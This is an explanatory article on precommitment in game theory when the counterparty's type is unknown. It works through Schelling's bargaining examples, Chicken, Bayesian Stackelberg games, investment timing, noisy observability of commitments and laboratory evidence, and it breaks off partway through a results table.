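# Precommitment When the Counterparty's Type Is Unknown

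## What does it mean to commit before you know whom you face?

A precommitment is a step a party takes now to hold itself to a stated course later, either by removing one of its other options or by making that option less attractive. Some people precommit to control their own behavior, as when a dieter bets a friend that he will keep to his diet. In the theory of bargaining and conflict, the aim is usually to change what someone else does. That other party, who may be a rival, customer, enemy or partner, is called the counterparty. The subject is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other side will do.

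The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic account of precommitment. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then spent five years watching people use it in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### Why tying one's own hands can pay

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts with a puzzle about haggling. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller would accept much less, and each knows this about the other. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, so each could always concede a little more. Each also knows that the other could, so nothing in the situation determines the price.

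The buyer can settle this by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, or else forfeit $5,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He no longer needs to pretend that $16,000 is his limit, because it now is. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she accepts, and the buyer gets a better price because he has fewer options. Schelling called this kind of tactic a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

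Schelling admitted that the bet is artificial, but he gave many more realistic examples. Union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. A government sends negotiators whose position the legislature has fixed by law, when the legislature will not meet again in time to change it. A motorist leaves a claim to an insurance company, whose threat to sue is more believable than his because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Others publicly stake their own reputation, or tie a demand to a principle that they would discredit by giving way. Some commitments are physical, such as sending a small force of troops to a place they could not escape.

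Each of these devices leaves the final decision with the counterparty but makes the committer's preferred outcome the counterparty's best remaining choice. Few of them are foolproof. For example, the seller of the house could find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way to commit themselves. He concluded that it is largely an empirical question who can commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side will understand the commitment.

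A seller who has never heard of the bet will go on asking for $19,000, and the buyer will have given up his flexibility for nothing. Telling her about the bet may not be enough, because the committer has to convey evidence that the commitment exists. Schelling (1960) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the earlier essay, that a person can send a signed check by mail but cannot prove over the telephone that the check bears a genuine signature.

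### Threats and promises

The house buyer's bet fixes an action, while a threat fixes how one party will react if the other does something first. Schelling used the word "threat" only for cases in which the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the time came. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat in this sense, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway.

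This makes threats hard to believe. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains that if a threat or promise is worth making only for its effect on the other side's choice, there is no general reason to expect anyone to honor it after that choice. Something has to bind the threatener beforehand, such as a bet, an agent or a reputation.

Promises have the same weakness, but the recipient has a different role. Schelling preferred to define a promise as a commitment that the second party can enforce or release as it chooses. He noted that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow because nobody would lend money to a company that could not be held to its word. This power to enforce is missing when a kidnapper loses his nerve. He would like to let his victim go, and the victim would gladly swear to keep quiet, but neither can find a way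 to make the oath binding.

Threats and promises often have to come together. In one of Schelling's examples, Column chooses first and Row then responds:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Top** | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 4, Column 4 |
| **Row chooses Bottom** | Row 1, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 0 |

If Row cannot commit, Column chooses Left, Row answers with Top to get 2 instead of 1, and Column gets 5. Row would like to make Column choose Right by threatening to answer Left with Bottom. The threat alone fails because Column can see that Row would also answer Right with Bottom, taking 5 and leaving Column with nothing, so Column does better to choose Left and accept 1. Row must also promise to answer Right with Top. Column then gets 4 from Right but only 1 from Left, so Column chooses Right and both get 4. The threat and promise together form a conditional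 commitment, one whose required action depends on what the other side does.

### Chicken, and the driver nobody knows

The best-known illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken. Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the nuclear policies of East and West to a sport in which two drivers head toward each other at high speed down the middle of a straight road. The first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Any payoffs with the right order will do, and these are easy to work with (the first driver's payoff comes first):

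| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the first driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the second driver can see it, the second driver has two outcomes left, −1 if he swerves and −10 if he does not. He swerves, and the first driver wins. In Schelling's 1956 version, a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, which has the same effect once the other driver realizes it.

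Boing Boing's *Brexit, Chicken and Ulysses Pacts* (2017), a popular retelling of the story in which a driver playing chicken throws out his steering wheel, says the other driver will "almost certainly" swerve. The trick works on a driver who sees the wheel fly past, prefers embarrassment to death, and can still steer. But the other driver may be drunk, looking at the radio, or so attached to his reputation that he prefers the crash. A counterparty that changes its choice when it learns of a credible commitment is a responsive type, and one that acts the same way regardless is an unresponsive type.

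Suppose the first driver believes that the other is responsive with probability *p* and otherwise will go straight whatever he sees. Throwing away the wheel yields 1 against a responsive driver and −10 against the other type, an average of 11*p* − 10. If a responsive driver would also swerve when he sees no commitment, keeping the wheel and swerving yields 0 against him and −1 against the other type, an average of *p* − 1. Commitment is then better only if *p* is above 0.9. If the responsive driver would instead go straight, swerving yields −1 against both types, and the threshold drops to 9/11, about 0.82. With a crash worth −100 rather than −10, the first threshold rises to 0.99. So commitment can be a poor gamble even when the other driver is probably responsive, although it always works against a driver known to be responsive.

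(An unresponsive driver who always swerves is harmless. Against him, going straight wins with or without a steering wheel.)

Schelling knew he was assuming much of this away. For the sample games in his 1956 essay, he stipulated that all the payoffs were obvious to both players, and he warned that a negotiator might commit to a position that the other side was unable to concede. In his 1960 book, he allowed for some chance that a player would make a mistake or act on payoffs that the other had misjudged, so that even a fully committed threat might go unheeded. He also doubted that people could work out the other side's payoffs by introspection. He observed that the father of a kidnapped boy will not learn much about the kidnapper's lowest price by imagining what he would accept in the kidnapper's place.

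Much of the advantage Schelling saw in commitment comes from moving first, which usually means acting before the counterparty has shown what it is like. The committing party therefore doesn't know whether the other will yield, answer restraint with restraint, or ignore the commitment. The counterparty may also have made a commitment of its own, in which case both sides find out too late, like two drivers in a game of chicken who have each thrown away the steering wheel. Competing AI developers have faced the same uncertainty when they publicly pledged restraint without knowing what their rivals would do.

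### Types, and the moment of commitment

Building a theory in which the other driver might be reckless is hard, because each driver has guesses about the other, and guesses about the other's guesses, with no obvious place to stop. The economist John Harsanyi found a way to handle this in work published in 1967 and 1968. Myerson counts that work among the advances game theorists needed to match the scope of Schelling's examples.

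Harsanyi models a game with unknown types as if chance moved first. Chance draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know, called the prior. A player's type is whatever it privately knows about itself that matters to the game: its aims, strength, costs or ability to back down. Each player then sees only its own type and uses the prior to work out the odds on the others' types. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every type the player might be. In equilibrium, each type's action is the best it can do on average, given those odds and the other players' strategies.

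In Chicken, the prior might assign an 80 percent chance to a responsive driver and 20 percent to one who never swerves. Throwing away the wheel is then worth −1.2 on average, which is worse than swerving under either assumption about what the responsive driver would otherwise do. This conclusion depends on both drivers sharing the same prior. It deserves some suspicion, because two strangers on a road have no particular reason to start from the same odds.

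The device also lets us say exactly when a party commits. In a card game, the players are at the *ex ante* stage before the deal, when nobody knows any hand. They reach the *interim* stage once each has looked at her own cards but not at anyone else's, and the *ex post* stage when all the cards are face up. A player might vow before the deal to bet on every hand, hoping to frighten the others into folding. That policy could be sensible ex ante but look dreadful at the interim stage, when she sees her cards. Whether it was a mistake ex post depends on what the others were holding.

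Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, models this timing by extending earlier work by the economist Vincent Crawford. Two bargainers each demand a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each must either stick to its demand or accept the other's offer at a cost. The bargainers commit ex ante, knowing only the probability distribution of those costs when they make their demands. In one version, each side then learns only its own cost before choosing, which is the interim position. In another, both learn both costs. A bargainer therefore makes its demand without knowing its own type or its opponent's, so it doesn't know whether it will be able to stick to that demand.

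### Three senses of "bind"

Once types are uncertain, the question "does the commitment bind?" has at least three meanings. *Self-binding* means the committer cannot back out without a substantial loss. *Influence* means the counterparty changes its choice. *Durability* means the committer still keeps the commitment once both sides know each other's types. In the simple version of Chicken, all three occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but any one can occur alone.

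A successful bluff influences the other party without binding the bluffer. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver throws a spare steering wheel out of the window but keeps the real one, and the other driver swerves. The bluffer could still have swerved, and would have if the other driver had turned out to be reckless.

The house example illustrates self-binding alone if the buyer stakes only $2,000 on his bet and doesn't tell the seller about it. She holds out for $17,000, which turns out to be the least she can accept. Buying at that price means forfeiting the stake, but the total of $19,000 is still less than the $20,000 the house is worth to him, so he buys. The bet costs him $2,000 without lowering her price, and he abandons it once he discovers her type.

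A commitment can be durable without being hard to reverse or influencing the counterparty. A shopkeeper announces that she will close on Sundays, hoping that her rival across the street will do the same. The rival opens every Sunday, but she stays closed because her Sunday sales never covered the wages. She kept her word after learning what sort of rival she had, even though she could have reopened at any time at no cost and her announcement had not influenced the rival.

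When the counterparty is unknown, a durable commitment can also hurt the committer. Schelling noticed that once a threat fails to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it, since carrying it out would only hurt them. An escape route would then be welcome, but he also recognized that any loophole the threatened party can see weakens the threat from the start. A driver who hides a second steering wheel under the seat is safer against a reckless stranger, but a responsive one who sees it has less reason to swerve.

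## When is committing early better than waiting to learn?

The driver in a game of Chicken has to decide whether to commit before he knows anything about the other driver. A negotiator can often wait, learn what sort of counterparty she faces, and commit only if it still looks worthwhile. Waiting protects her from committing against someone who will never yield, but it also gives someone who would have yielded the chance to commit first.

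### A rule for deciding

Suppose two companies each want their own charging plug to become the industry standard. If one stands firm and the other yields, the firm company earns 4 and the other earns −2, because it has to retool its factory. If both stand firm, customers stay away and each company earns −10.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is responsive. Otherwise it stands firm whatever the company does. Committing now earns 4 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, for an average of:

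4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10

If the company waits, it learns the rival's type. It yields to an unresponsive rival and earns −2. Against a responsive rival, it still manages to commit first with probability *s*, and earns 4. The rest of the time the rival has already committed, so the company yields and earns −2. The average from waiting is:

*p*[4*s* − 2(1 − *s*)] − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*ps* − 2

Committing early is better when 14*p* − 10 is greater than 6*ps* − 2, which means that *p* must exceed 8/(14 − 6*s*).

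| Chance of still committing first (*s*) | Average from waiting | Commit now if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 3*p* − 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 6*p* − 2 | 1 (never) |

When *s* is 0, the company learns the rival's type too late to do anything except yield, so the only benefit of waiting is avoiding the standoff. Committing can then be right even when it loses money on average. At *p* = 0.6, for example, committing earns −1.6 on average, while waiting earns −2.

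If waiting would leave the company an even chance of committing first, it needs to be more confident to justify committing now. At *p* = 0.65, committing now earns −0.9 and waiting earns −0.05. With the same beliefs about its rival, the company should therefore commit now if waiting would forfeit its chance to commit first, and wait if it would still have an even chance.

When *s* is 1, the company can do anything later that it could do now, and it will know more by then. Even if it is 99 percent sure that the rival will yield, waiting earns 3.94 and committing now earns 3.86. The case for committing early therefore depends entirely on the risk that the rival will commit first, and confidence that the rival will yield is not in itself a reason to hurry.

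Early commitment gains 6 when the rival is responsive and would otherwise have committed first, and it loses 8 when the rival is unresponsive. The rule is therefore equivalent to committing early if 6*p*(1 − *s*) is greater than 8(1 − *p*). As in Chicken, a more damaging standoff would raise the cutoff.

The example makes waiting look better than it often is, because the company learns the rival's type for certain and at no cost. It also treats *s* as fixed, but a rival that does the same calculation may hurry too, so both may commit before either learns anything.

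### When nobody can defend a prior

Applying the rule requires a value for *p*, but a rough one may be enough. If the company thinks *p* is between 0.6 and 0.9, and waiting would forfeit its chance to commit, it should commit now, because the whole range is above the cutoff of 0.57. If *s* is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.73, which falls inside the range, so the better choice depends on where in the range *p* lies.

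Sometimes even a range would be a guess, for instance when the rival has just arrived from another industry. The company can then compare regrets instead. The regret of a choice is the difference between what it earns and what the best choice would have earned against the same type of rival. With *s* at 0, the payoffs and regrets are:

| | Responsive rival | Unresponsive rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit now** | 4 (regret 0) | −10 (regret 8) |
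| **Wait** | −2 (regret 6) | −2 (regret 0) |

The largest regret from committing is 8 and the largest from waiting is 6, so a company that wants to limit its largest regret should wait. It can do better by committing with probability 3/7, which gives it an average regret of about 3.4 against either type.

This advice is weaker than it looks. If a standoff cost 7 instead of 10, the regret from committing against an unresponsive rival would be only 5, and the company should commit. Also, with only two types and two options, choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret always gives the same answer as setting *p* to 0.5, so the company acts as if the odds were even, though it never named a prior.

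A more cautious company might compare only the worst outcomes, which are −10 for committing and −2 for waiting. It would then always wait, even with good evidence that nine rivals in ten yield. That seems too cautious, since committing earns 2.6 on average when *p* is 0.9 and there is no second chance.

### One commitment for every type

The plug maker had only one commitment to consider. A party with many possible commitments has a harder problem, because it must choose one to use against every type of counterparty. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets in which one company moves first and another sees the move and responds. In the Bayesian version, the leader knows only how likely each type of follower is.

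Li and Zhu (2022), in *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*, give an example with an established company and a start-up. The start-up can make only one product, which is product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. The established company earns 1 if the start-up stays out of the market and 0 if it enters. It can put its resources behind either product, and it can choose between them at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. (A pure strategy picks one action for certain.)

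The established company can deter a start-up that makes product 1 by backing product 1 at least two-thirds of the time, and one that makes product 2 by backing product 2 at least half the time. These shares add up to more than one, so no single strategy can deter both. The company does best by deterring the likelier type, which earns it 0.55 on average. If it knew which start-up it faced, it could earn 1 every time.

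Mixed strategies are useful because a fixed plan can be too easy to exploit. If a guard announces that he will spend every night at the north warehouse, thieves can rob the south one without meeting him. If he commits instead to choosing a warehouse by coin toss each night, a thief who knows about the coin still has a one-half chance of running into him.

More generally, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy always does at least as well as in her favorite Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If the leader commits to her strategy from that equilibrium, the follower's equilibrium action is still a best reply, so she gets at least the same payoff, and some other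 commitment may get her more. The proof assumes that the follower sees the commitment perfectly and breaks ties in the leader's favor. A leader limited to pure strategies has no such guarantee, as the guard's fixed plan illustrates.

The argument still works when the follower has a private type, because each type's equilibrium action remains a best reply. But the result only compares committing with moving at the same time as the follower, given the same information about him. It therefore doesn't show that a leader should commit early when the leader could instead wait and learn the follower's type.

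In the start-up example, waiting can be better than committing early. Suppose the established company waits to find out which product the start-up makes, and that with probability *s* it still has time to commit. If it no longer has time, the start-up enters and the company earns 0. Waiting then earns *s* on average, which beats the best early commitment whenever *s* is above 0.55.

Finding the best commitment can also be difficult. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm became the first to study how hard the problem is for a computer, and they found it manageable when the leader knows the follower's payoffs. For each action the follower might choose, the computer finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that would lead the follower to choose that action. Each of these searches is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The computer then picks the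 strategy that is best for the leader.

Each type of follower may reply differently, so this method has to consider every combination of replies. With two possible replies and 20 types, there are more than a million combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that the problem remains NP-hard when the leader can also promise to pay the follower for particular outcomes.

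NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Security agencies have used models of this kind to plan airport patrols and assign air marshals to flights. The more serious difficulty is that a leader facing a stranger needs to know the possible types and their probabilities. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) noted in *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* that earlier methods took both the payoffs and the prior as given. A leader who meets followers repeatedly, as on a nightly patrol, can try different commitments and learn from the responses, but this approach is much less suited to a single standoff.

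Followers may also have reasons to hide their type from a leader who is trying to learn it. In a second version of Li and Zhu's example, the established company asks the start-up which product it makes, then gives it hints about which product the company is backing. If the start-up always answers honestly, the company's average rises from 0.55 to 0.8625. But a start-up that makes product 2 gets more useful hints by claiming to make product 1. If it lies, the company's average falls to 0.525, slightly less than if the company had never asked. Li and Zhu show that the company can still benefit from giving hints if it designs them with such lies in mind.

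### Commitment against flexibility

Companies face a similar choice when they decide when to build a factory. A company that builds a large factory early may lead its rival to produce less, but a company that waits can choose a size that suits the market. Spencer and Brander (1992) compared these advantages in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, summarizes their result as showing that early commitment is better than staying flexible unless uncertainty is too large.

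A simplified version of an example from Ruble's paper shows why. Two companies sell the same product, and its price is 1 minus their total output. Capacity costs 0.5 per unit today. Later it will cost either 0.5 + *a* or 0.5 − *a*, with equal probability. A company that builds early does best with a capacity of 0.25. If it waits, both companies choose their capacity simultaneously after learning the cost.

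| Size of the cost swing (*a*) | Average profit from building early | Average profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0313 | 0.0278 |
| 0.1 | 0.0313 | 0.0289 |
| 0.2 | 0.0313 | 0.0322 |

Waiting becomes better once *a* passes about 0.18. Larger cost swings help the company that waits because it can produce a lot when capacity is cheap and very little when it is expensive. It therefore gains more from a low cost than it loses from a high one.

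The company may also be able to commit partially. With *a* at 0.2, it can build 0.15 units now and add more later only if the cost falls. Its average profit is then 0.0328, higher than if it built everything early or waited. Ruble credits the economist Giovanni Maggi with the general result that some early capacity is worthwhile unless costs could rise enough to shut down the whole industry. A first mover that already knew the cost would be high would build the same 0.15 units, so the company never regrets building them. The gain over waiting is only about 2 percent, though, and it shrinks as the swing gets larger. Partial commitment also requires something divisible, so it isn't available to a driver who commits by throwing away the steering wheel.

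A company can also commit early to avoid being second. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, study investment by otherwise identical companies facing uncertain demand. If a company can fix the size of its investment at once, one may invest early and the other may prefer to wait. For example, Philips decided to set up a compact disc plant in the United States only after Sony's was fully operational.

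Factories take time to build, and until one is finished its owner can still change its size, so a rival that starts early can persuade the owner to build less. Dewit and Leahy cite the chemical company Kerr-McGee, which announced investment plans before Du Pont had finished expanding and so forced Du Pont to revise its plans. In their model, this gives both companies a reason to invest early when uncertainty is low, but both wait when it is high. They describe early investment as "aggressive" when a company hopes to become the leader and "defensive" when it mainly wants to avoid becoming the follower.

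Greater uncertainty can favor committing early. In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2005) study companies that gain from being first but also benefit when others invest. They find that greater uncertainty can raise the value of leading by more than the value of following, so a company has to move sooner to avoid losing the lead. *Inflexible Repositioning*, a later paper that models companies choosing their positions in a market, finds that rigidity becomes more valuable relative to flexibility as demand becomes more uncertain, and that one company's rigidity can also benefit its flexible rival.

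This research is mostly about companies that are unsure about costs or demand, so it is only a partial guide to facing an unknown counterparty. A company that waits will learn about demand no matter what its rival does, but what it learns about the rival depends on how the rival behaves.

### Learning from silence

*Brook no compromise* (Yao 2024) models this problem. Two political factions both want to replace the status quo, but each prefers a different reform. A "soft" faction would accept the other side's reform if the alternative were the status quo, and a "hard" faction would not. Neither knows which kind the other is. Opportunities to commit arrive at random, since a faction can't always muster the votes or troops when it wants them. A faction that commits permanently rules out the other side's reform, so the other side must accept the remaining reform or keep the status quo.

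A hard faction commits at its first opportunity because it has no use for a compromise. A soft faction waits at first because, if it commits against a hard opponent, both are stuck with the status quo when it could have had the opponent's reform. But a hard opponent would have committed as soon as it could, so the longer the opponent goes without committing, the more likely it is to be soft. A soft opponent is drawing the same conclusion about the faction and will soon be ready to commit. Yao shows that after a particular time, a soft faction will take its next opportunity to commit.

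(In bargaining models where both sides start with high demands and can only concede, silence has the opposite meaning. The longer an opponent holds out, the more stubborn it seems.)

If neither side's type can leak, a soft faction becomes willing to commit when the odds that its opponent is hard fall to:

½ × (1 + *m*/*n*) × (value of its own reform over the other's) / (value of the other's reform over the status quo)

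Here *m* is how often a soft faction gets an opportunity to commit, and *n* is how often a hard one does. The ½ appears because two soft factions are equally likely to get the next opportunity, which is like setting *s* to 0.5 in the plug example. The term in brackets is there because a soft faction that waits may still commit against a hard opponent later, which makes waiting less attractive than it was for the plug maker.

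Suppose, using some values from Yao's charts, that a hard faction gets an opportunity to commit once a month on average and a soft faction gets one every three months. For a soft faction, getting its own reform instead of the other's is worth half as much as escaping the status quo. If the soft faction starts out 80 percent sure that its opponent is hard, it should wait until that probability falls to 25 percent, which takes about two and a half months if the opponent does not commit. Against a hard opponent, a soft faction that never waited would have a 25 percent chance of committing first and preserving the status quo by mistake. Waiting cuts that chance to about 2 percent.

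A soft faction commits immediately if it starts out confident enough that its opponent is soft, or if it cares enough about getting its own reform. Yao's main example is the 2017 attempt by Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives to repeal the Affordable Care Act. They brought a partial repeal to the floor, confident that the ultraconservative Freedom Caucus would support it. The caucus withheld its votes, the leaders had to pull the bill, and the law stayed in place. The case fits the model's account of mistakenly committing against an opponent that won't yield, but not its assumption that a commitment is final, since the House passed a revised bill that May.

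Yao's most surprising result is that a faction that fears exposure waits longer to commit. Once everyone knows that a faction is soft, an opponent of either type wants to commit right away. The exposed faction therefore learns less from the opponent's silence and has to wait longer before committing. The mere possibility of leaks has a similar effect. If soft factions' types often leak, the absence of a leak is weaker evidence that the opponent is soft. In the example above, suppose a soft faction's type leaks once every three months on average, while a hard faction still either commits or has its type leaked about once a month. The wait then grows from about 2.5 months to 3.7. Soft factions make fewer mistakes as a result, and Yao finds that they are better off ex ante.

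That conclusion depends on her assumption that delay itself does no harm. If the status quo does damage every month, the damage from a longer wait could outweigh the mistakes it prevents. A known deadline also gives soft factions a reason to commit sooner, and if it is early enough, both types act quickly and neither can learn much from the other.

Yao also assumes that hard factions reveal themselves, by committing or through leaks, at least as fast as soft ones would. Without this assumption, silence eventually stops being reassuring, because once soft factions have begun to take their opportunities, those that still have not acted are more likely to be hard.

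## Does a commitment work if the other side cannot see or trust it fully?

Most models of commitment assume that the second mover sees exactly what the first mover did. The driver who throws away his steering wheel relies on this, and so does the proof that a leader gains by committing to a mixed strategy. In practice, people often learn about a commitment from a rumor or an inspector who sometimes makes mistakes. They may also see the commitment clearly but not know how much the other side would lose by breaking it.

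### A slightly blurred view

Earlier models assumed both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that the first mover's advantage disappears with "even a slight amount of noise" in what the second mover sees.

His example has two players with two choices each, and Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs. They fit a story about two bakers in the same town. The leader installs a big oven or a small one, and the follower bakes a few loaves or many (the leader's payoff comes first):

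| | Follower bakes few | Follower bakes many |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader installs big oven** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader installs small oven** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader installs a small oven, because it earns him 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and bakes many loaves, so both earn 4. If she sees the oven before she chooses, she bakes few loaves against a big oven and many against a small one. The leader therefore commits to the big oven, which raises his earnings from 4 to 5 and lowers hers from 4 to 2.

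Now suppose that the follower can't see the oven and relies on a flour supplier, who describes it correctly 99 percent of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader always installs the big oven. In equilibrium each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy, so the follower would already be sure that the oven was big before hearing from the supplier. If he told her it was small, she would conclude that he had made one of his rare mistakes and bake few loaves anyway. But if she is going to bake few loaves no matter what she hears, the leader would rather install a small oven and earn 6.

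An equilibrium in which the leader always installs the small oven has no such problem. The follower bakes many loaves and assumes any talk of a big oven is mistaken, so a leader who installed a big oven would earn 3 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it is the same as when the bakers choose simultaneously.

A more accurate supplier would not help, even if he made only one mistake in a million. The argument holds as long as every report is possible with either oven. If the follower could see something that never happens with a big oven, she couldn't dismiss it as a mistake.

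The result is strange because the leader would commit if the follower simply believed the supplier. A big oven would then earn the leader 4.98 on average, and a small one 4.02. The follower ignores the supplier because she has nothing left to learn from him.

### Giving the follower something to learn

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on looking only at pure strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies that comes close to full commitment when the noise is small.

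With a supplier who is right 99 percent of the time, the leader in this equilibrium installs the big oven with probability 0.99 and the small one with probability 0.01. When the follower hears that the oven is small, the report is equally likely to be true or false, because small ovens are as rare as false reports. Both of her possible replies then earn her the same on average, and she bakes few loaves about 49 percent of the time. When she hears that the oven is big, she always bakes few. Either oven then earns the leader 4.99 on average, so he is willing to randomize, and he keeps almost the whole benefit of committing.

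With 90 percent accuracy he installs the big oven 90 percent of the time and earns 4.875. Turocy finds that this equilibrium disappears when accuracy falls below 75 percent. (It comes back when the supplier is wrong at least 75 percent of the time, since the follower can then believe the opposite of what he tells her.)

Turocy also finds a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely installs the big oven. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing among equilibria selects the one close to commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with several leaders and followers. They found that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives a little noise. This guarantee is weaker because the surviving outcome need not be the one a particular leader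 wants.

It is also hard to picture a baker deliberately buying the wrong oven one time in a hundred so that his rival keeps listening to the supplier. Each player has to randomize in exactly the proportions that leave the other indifferent, although neither gains anything by getting them right.

A more natural reason for the follower to pay attention to an imperfect signal of the leader's action is that she may not know what kind of leader she faces. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) adds this uncertainty to Bagwell's setting. The leader privately knows something, such as his costs, that affects his own choice but doesn't directly affect the follower's payoff.

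In the bakery example, suppose 80 percent of leaders have the payoffs in the table, 10 percent always install a big oven because they can get one cheaply, and 10 percent always install a small one because they can't borrow enough for a big one. The follower knows these percentages but not which type of leader she faces.

If ordinary leaders install big ovens, 90 percent of all ovens are big. When the supplier describes a small oven, there is only about an 8 percent chance that he is wrong, so the follower believes him and bakes many loaves. She also believes him when he describes a big oven, and bakes few. Because she responds to the supplier's description, an ordinary leader installs the big oven and earns 4.98.

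The equilibrium without commitment no longer holds. If ordinary leaders installed small ovens, a report of a big one would still be true about 92 percent of the time, so the follower would act on it and ordinary leaders would do better to install big ovens. In this example, each kind of unusual leader only has to be more likely than a mistake by the supplier, which has a 1 percent chance.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) quotes Maggi's general conclusion that with little noise "any equilibrium outcome must be close to the Stackelberg outcome". The exception is a possible range of types that all act alike, where the follower again has nothing to learn. So uncertainty about the committing party's type can help him, whereas in Chicken he was hurt by not knowing the other player's type.

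Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude more generally that when a follower is free to ignore a commitment, it can influence her only if she gains something by paying attention. They think she nearly always does, because people are never completely certain of someone else's rationality, preferences or beliefs. That seems right for strangers, who have even less reason for the certainty that Bagwell's argument requires.

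The problem is different when the follower sees the commitment either perfectly or not at all, and the leader doesn't know which. In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the leader earns 7 if he commits and the follower yields, 4 if he commits and she doesn't yield, and 6 if he makes no commitment and she expects none. He always commits if the chance that she sees the commitment is at least three-quarters, never commits if it is below two-thirds, and randomizes in between. In this setting, the follower can't choose to ignore what she sees, so the commitment has some value even when she would have guessed it correctly.

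### When looking costs something

Sometimes the follower can learn exactly what the leader has done, but only with some effort, such as reading a long contract. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit the economist Felix Várdy with showing in 2004 that if learning this takes any effort, however small, commitment loses its value in pure-strategy equilibrium.

Suppose the follower can look at the oven, but looking lowers her payoff by 0.05. If she is sure the oven is big, she won't look, because looking would leave her with 1.95 instead of 2. The leader can then install a small oven without her noticing, so she can't be sure it is big.

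As with noise, the leader can keep the full value of his commitment in a mixed equilibrium. He installs the big oven 95 percent of the time, and she looks half the time and otherwise bakes few loaves. A small oven would earn him 4 if she looked and 6 if she didn't, an average of 5, the same as the big one.

This way of preserving the value of commitment depends on the leader having only a few options. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, studied standard models of competition in quantities and prices, where a company can adjust its choice by small amounts. They found that when observing the leader's move has a small cost, both sides get the same payoffs as if the follower could never see it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that, under certain conditions, these games have no mixed equilibrium that could preserve the value of commitment.

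But commitment regains its value when Morgan and Várdy assume that people are not perfectly rational. One of their models uses quantal-response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but the more a mistake would reduce their payoff, the less often they make it. A follower who thinks the leader might make a mistake has some reason to check what the leader did.

### What people did in the laboratory

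Bagwell's prediction is easy to test because it requires followers to disregard a signal that is almost always right. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a game with the same structure as Bagwell's for real money. A leader who committed earned 4.80 German marks if the follower yielded and 1.60 if not. A leader who didn't commit earned 6.40 and 3.20 in the same two cases.

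In the noisy versions, the leader wrote his choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope, and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote his true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower read the outside, made her choice, and then opened the envelope. Everyone played several rounds but never met the same opponent twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

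The signal was right 100, 99 or 90 percent of the time. Each of these sessions had 20 leaders and 20 followers and lasted five rounds. Another group, with 11 leaders and 11 followers, played ten rounds with a signal that was right 90 percent of the time.

| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
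| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

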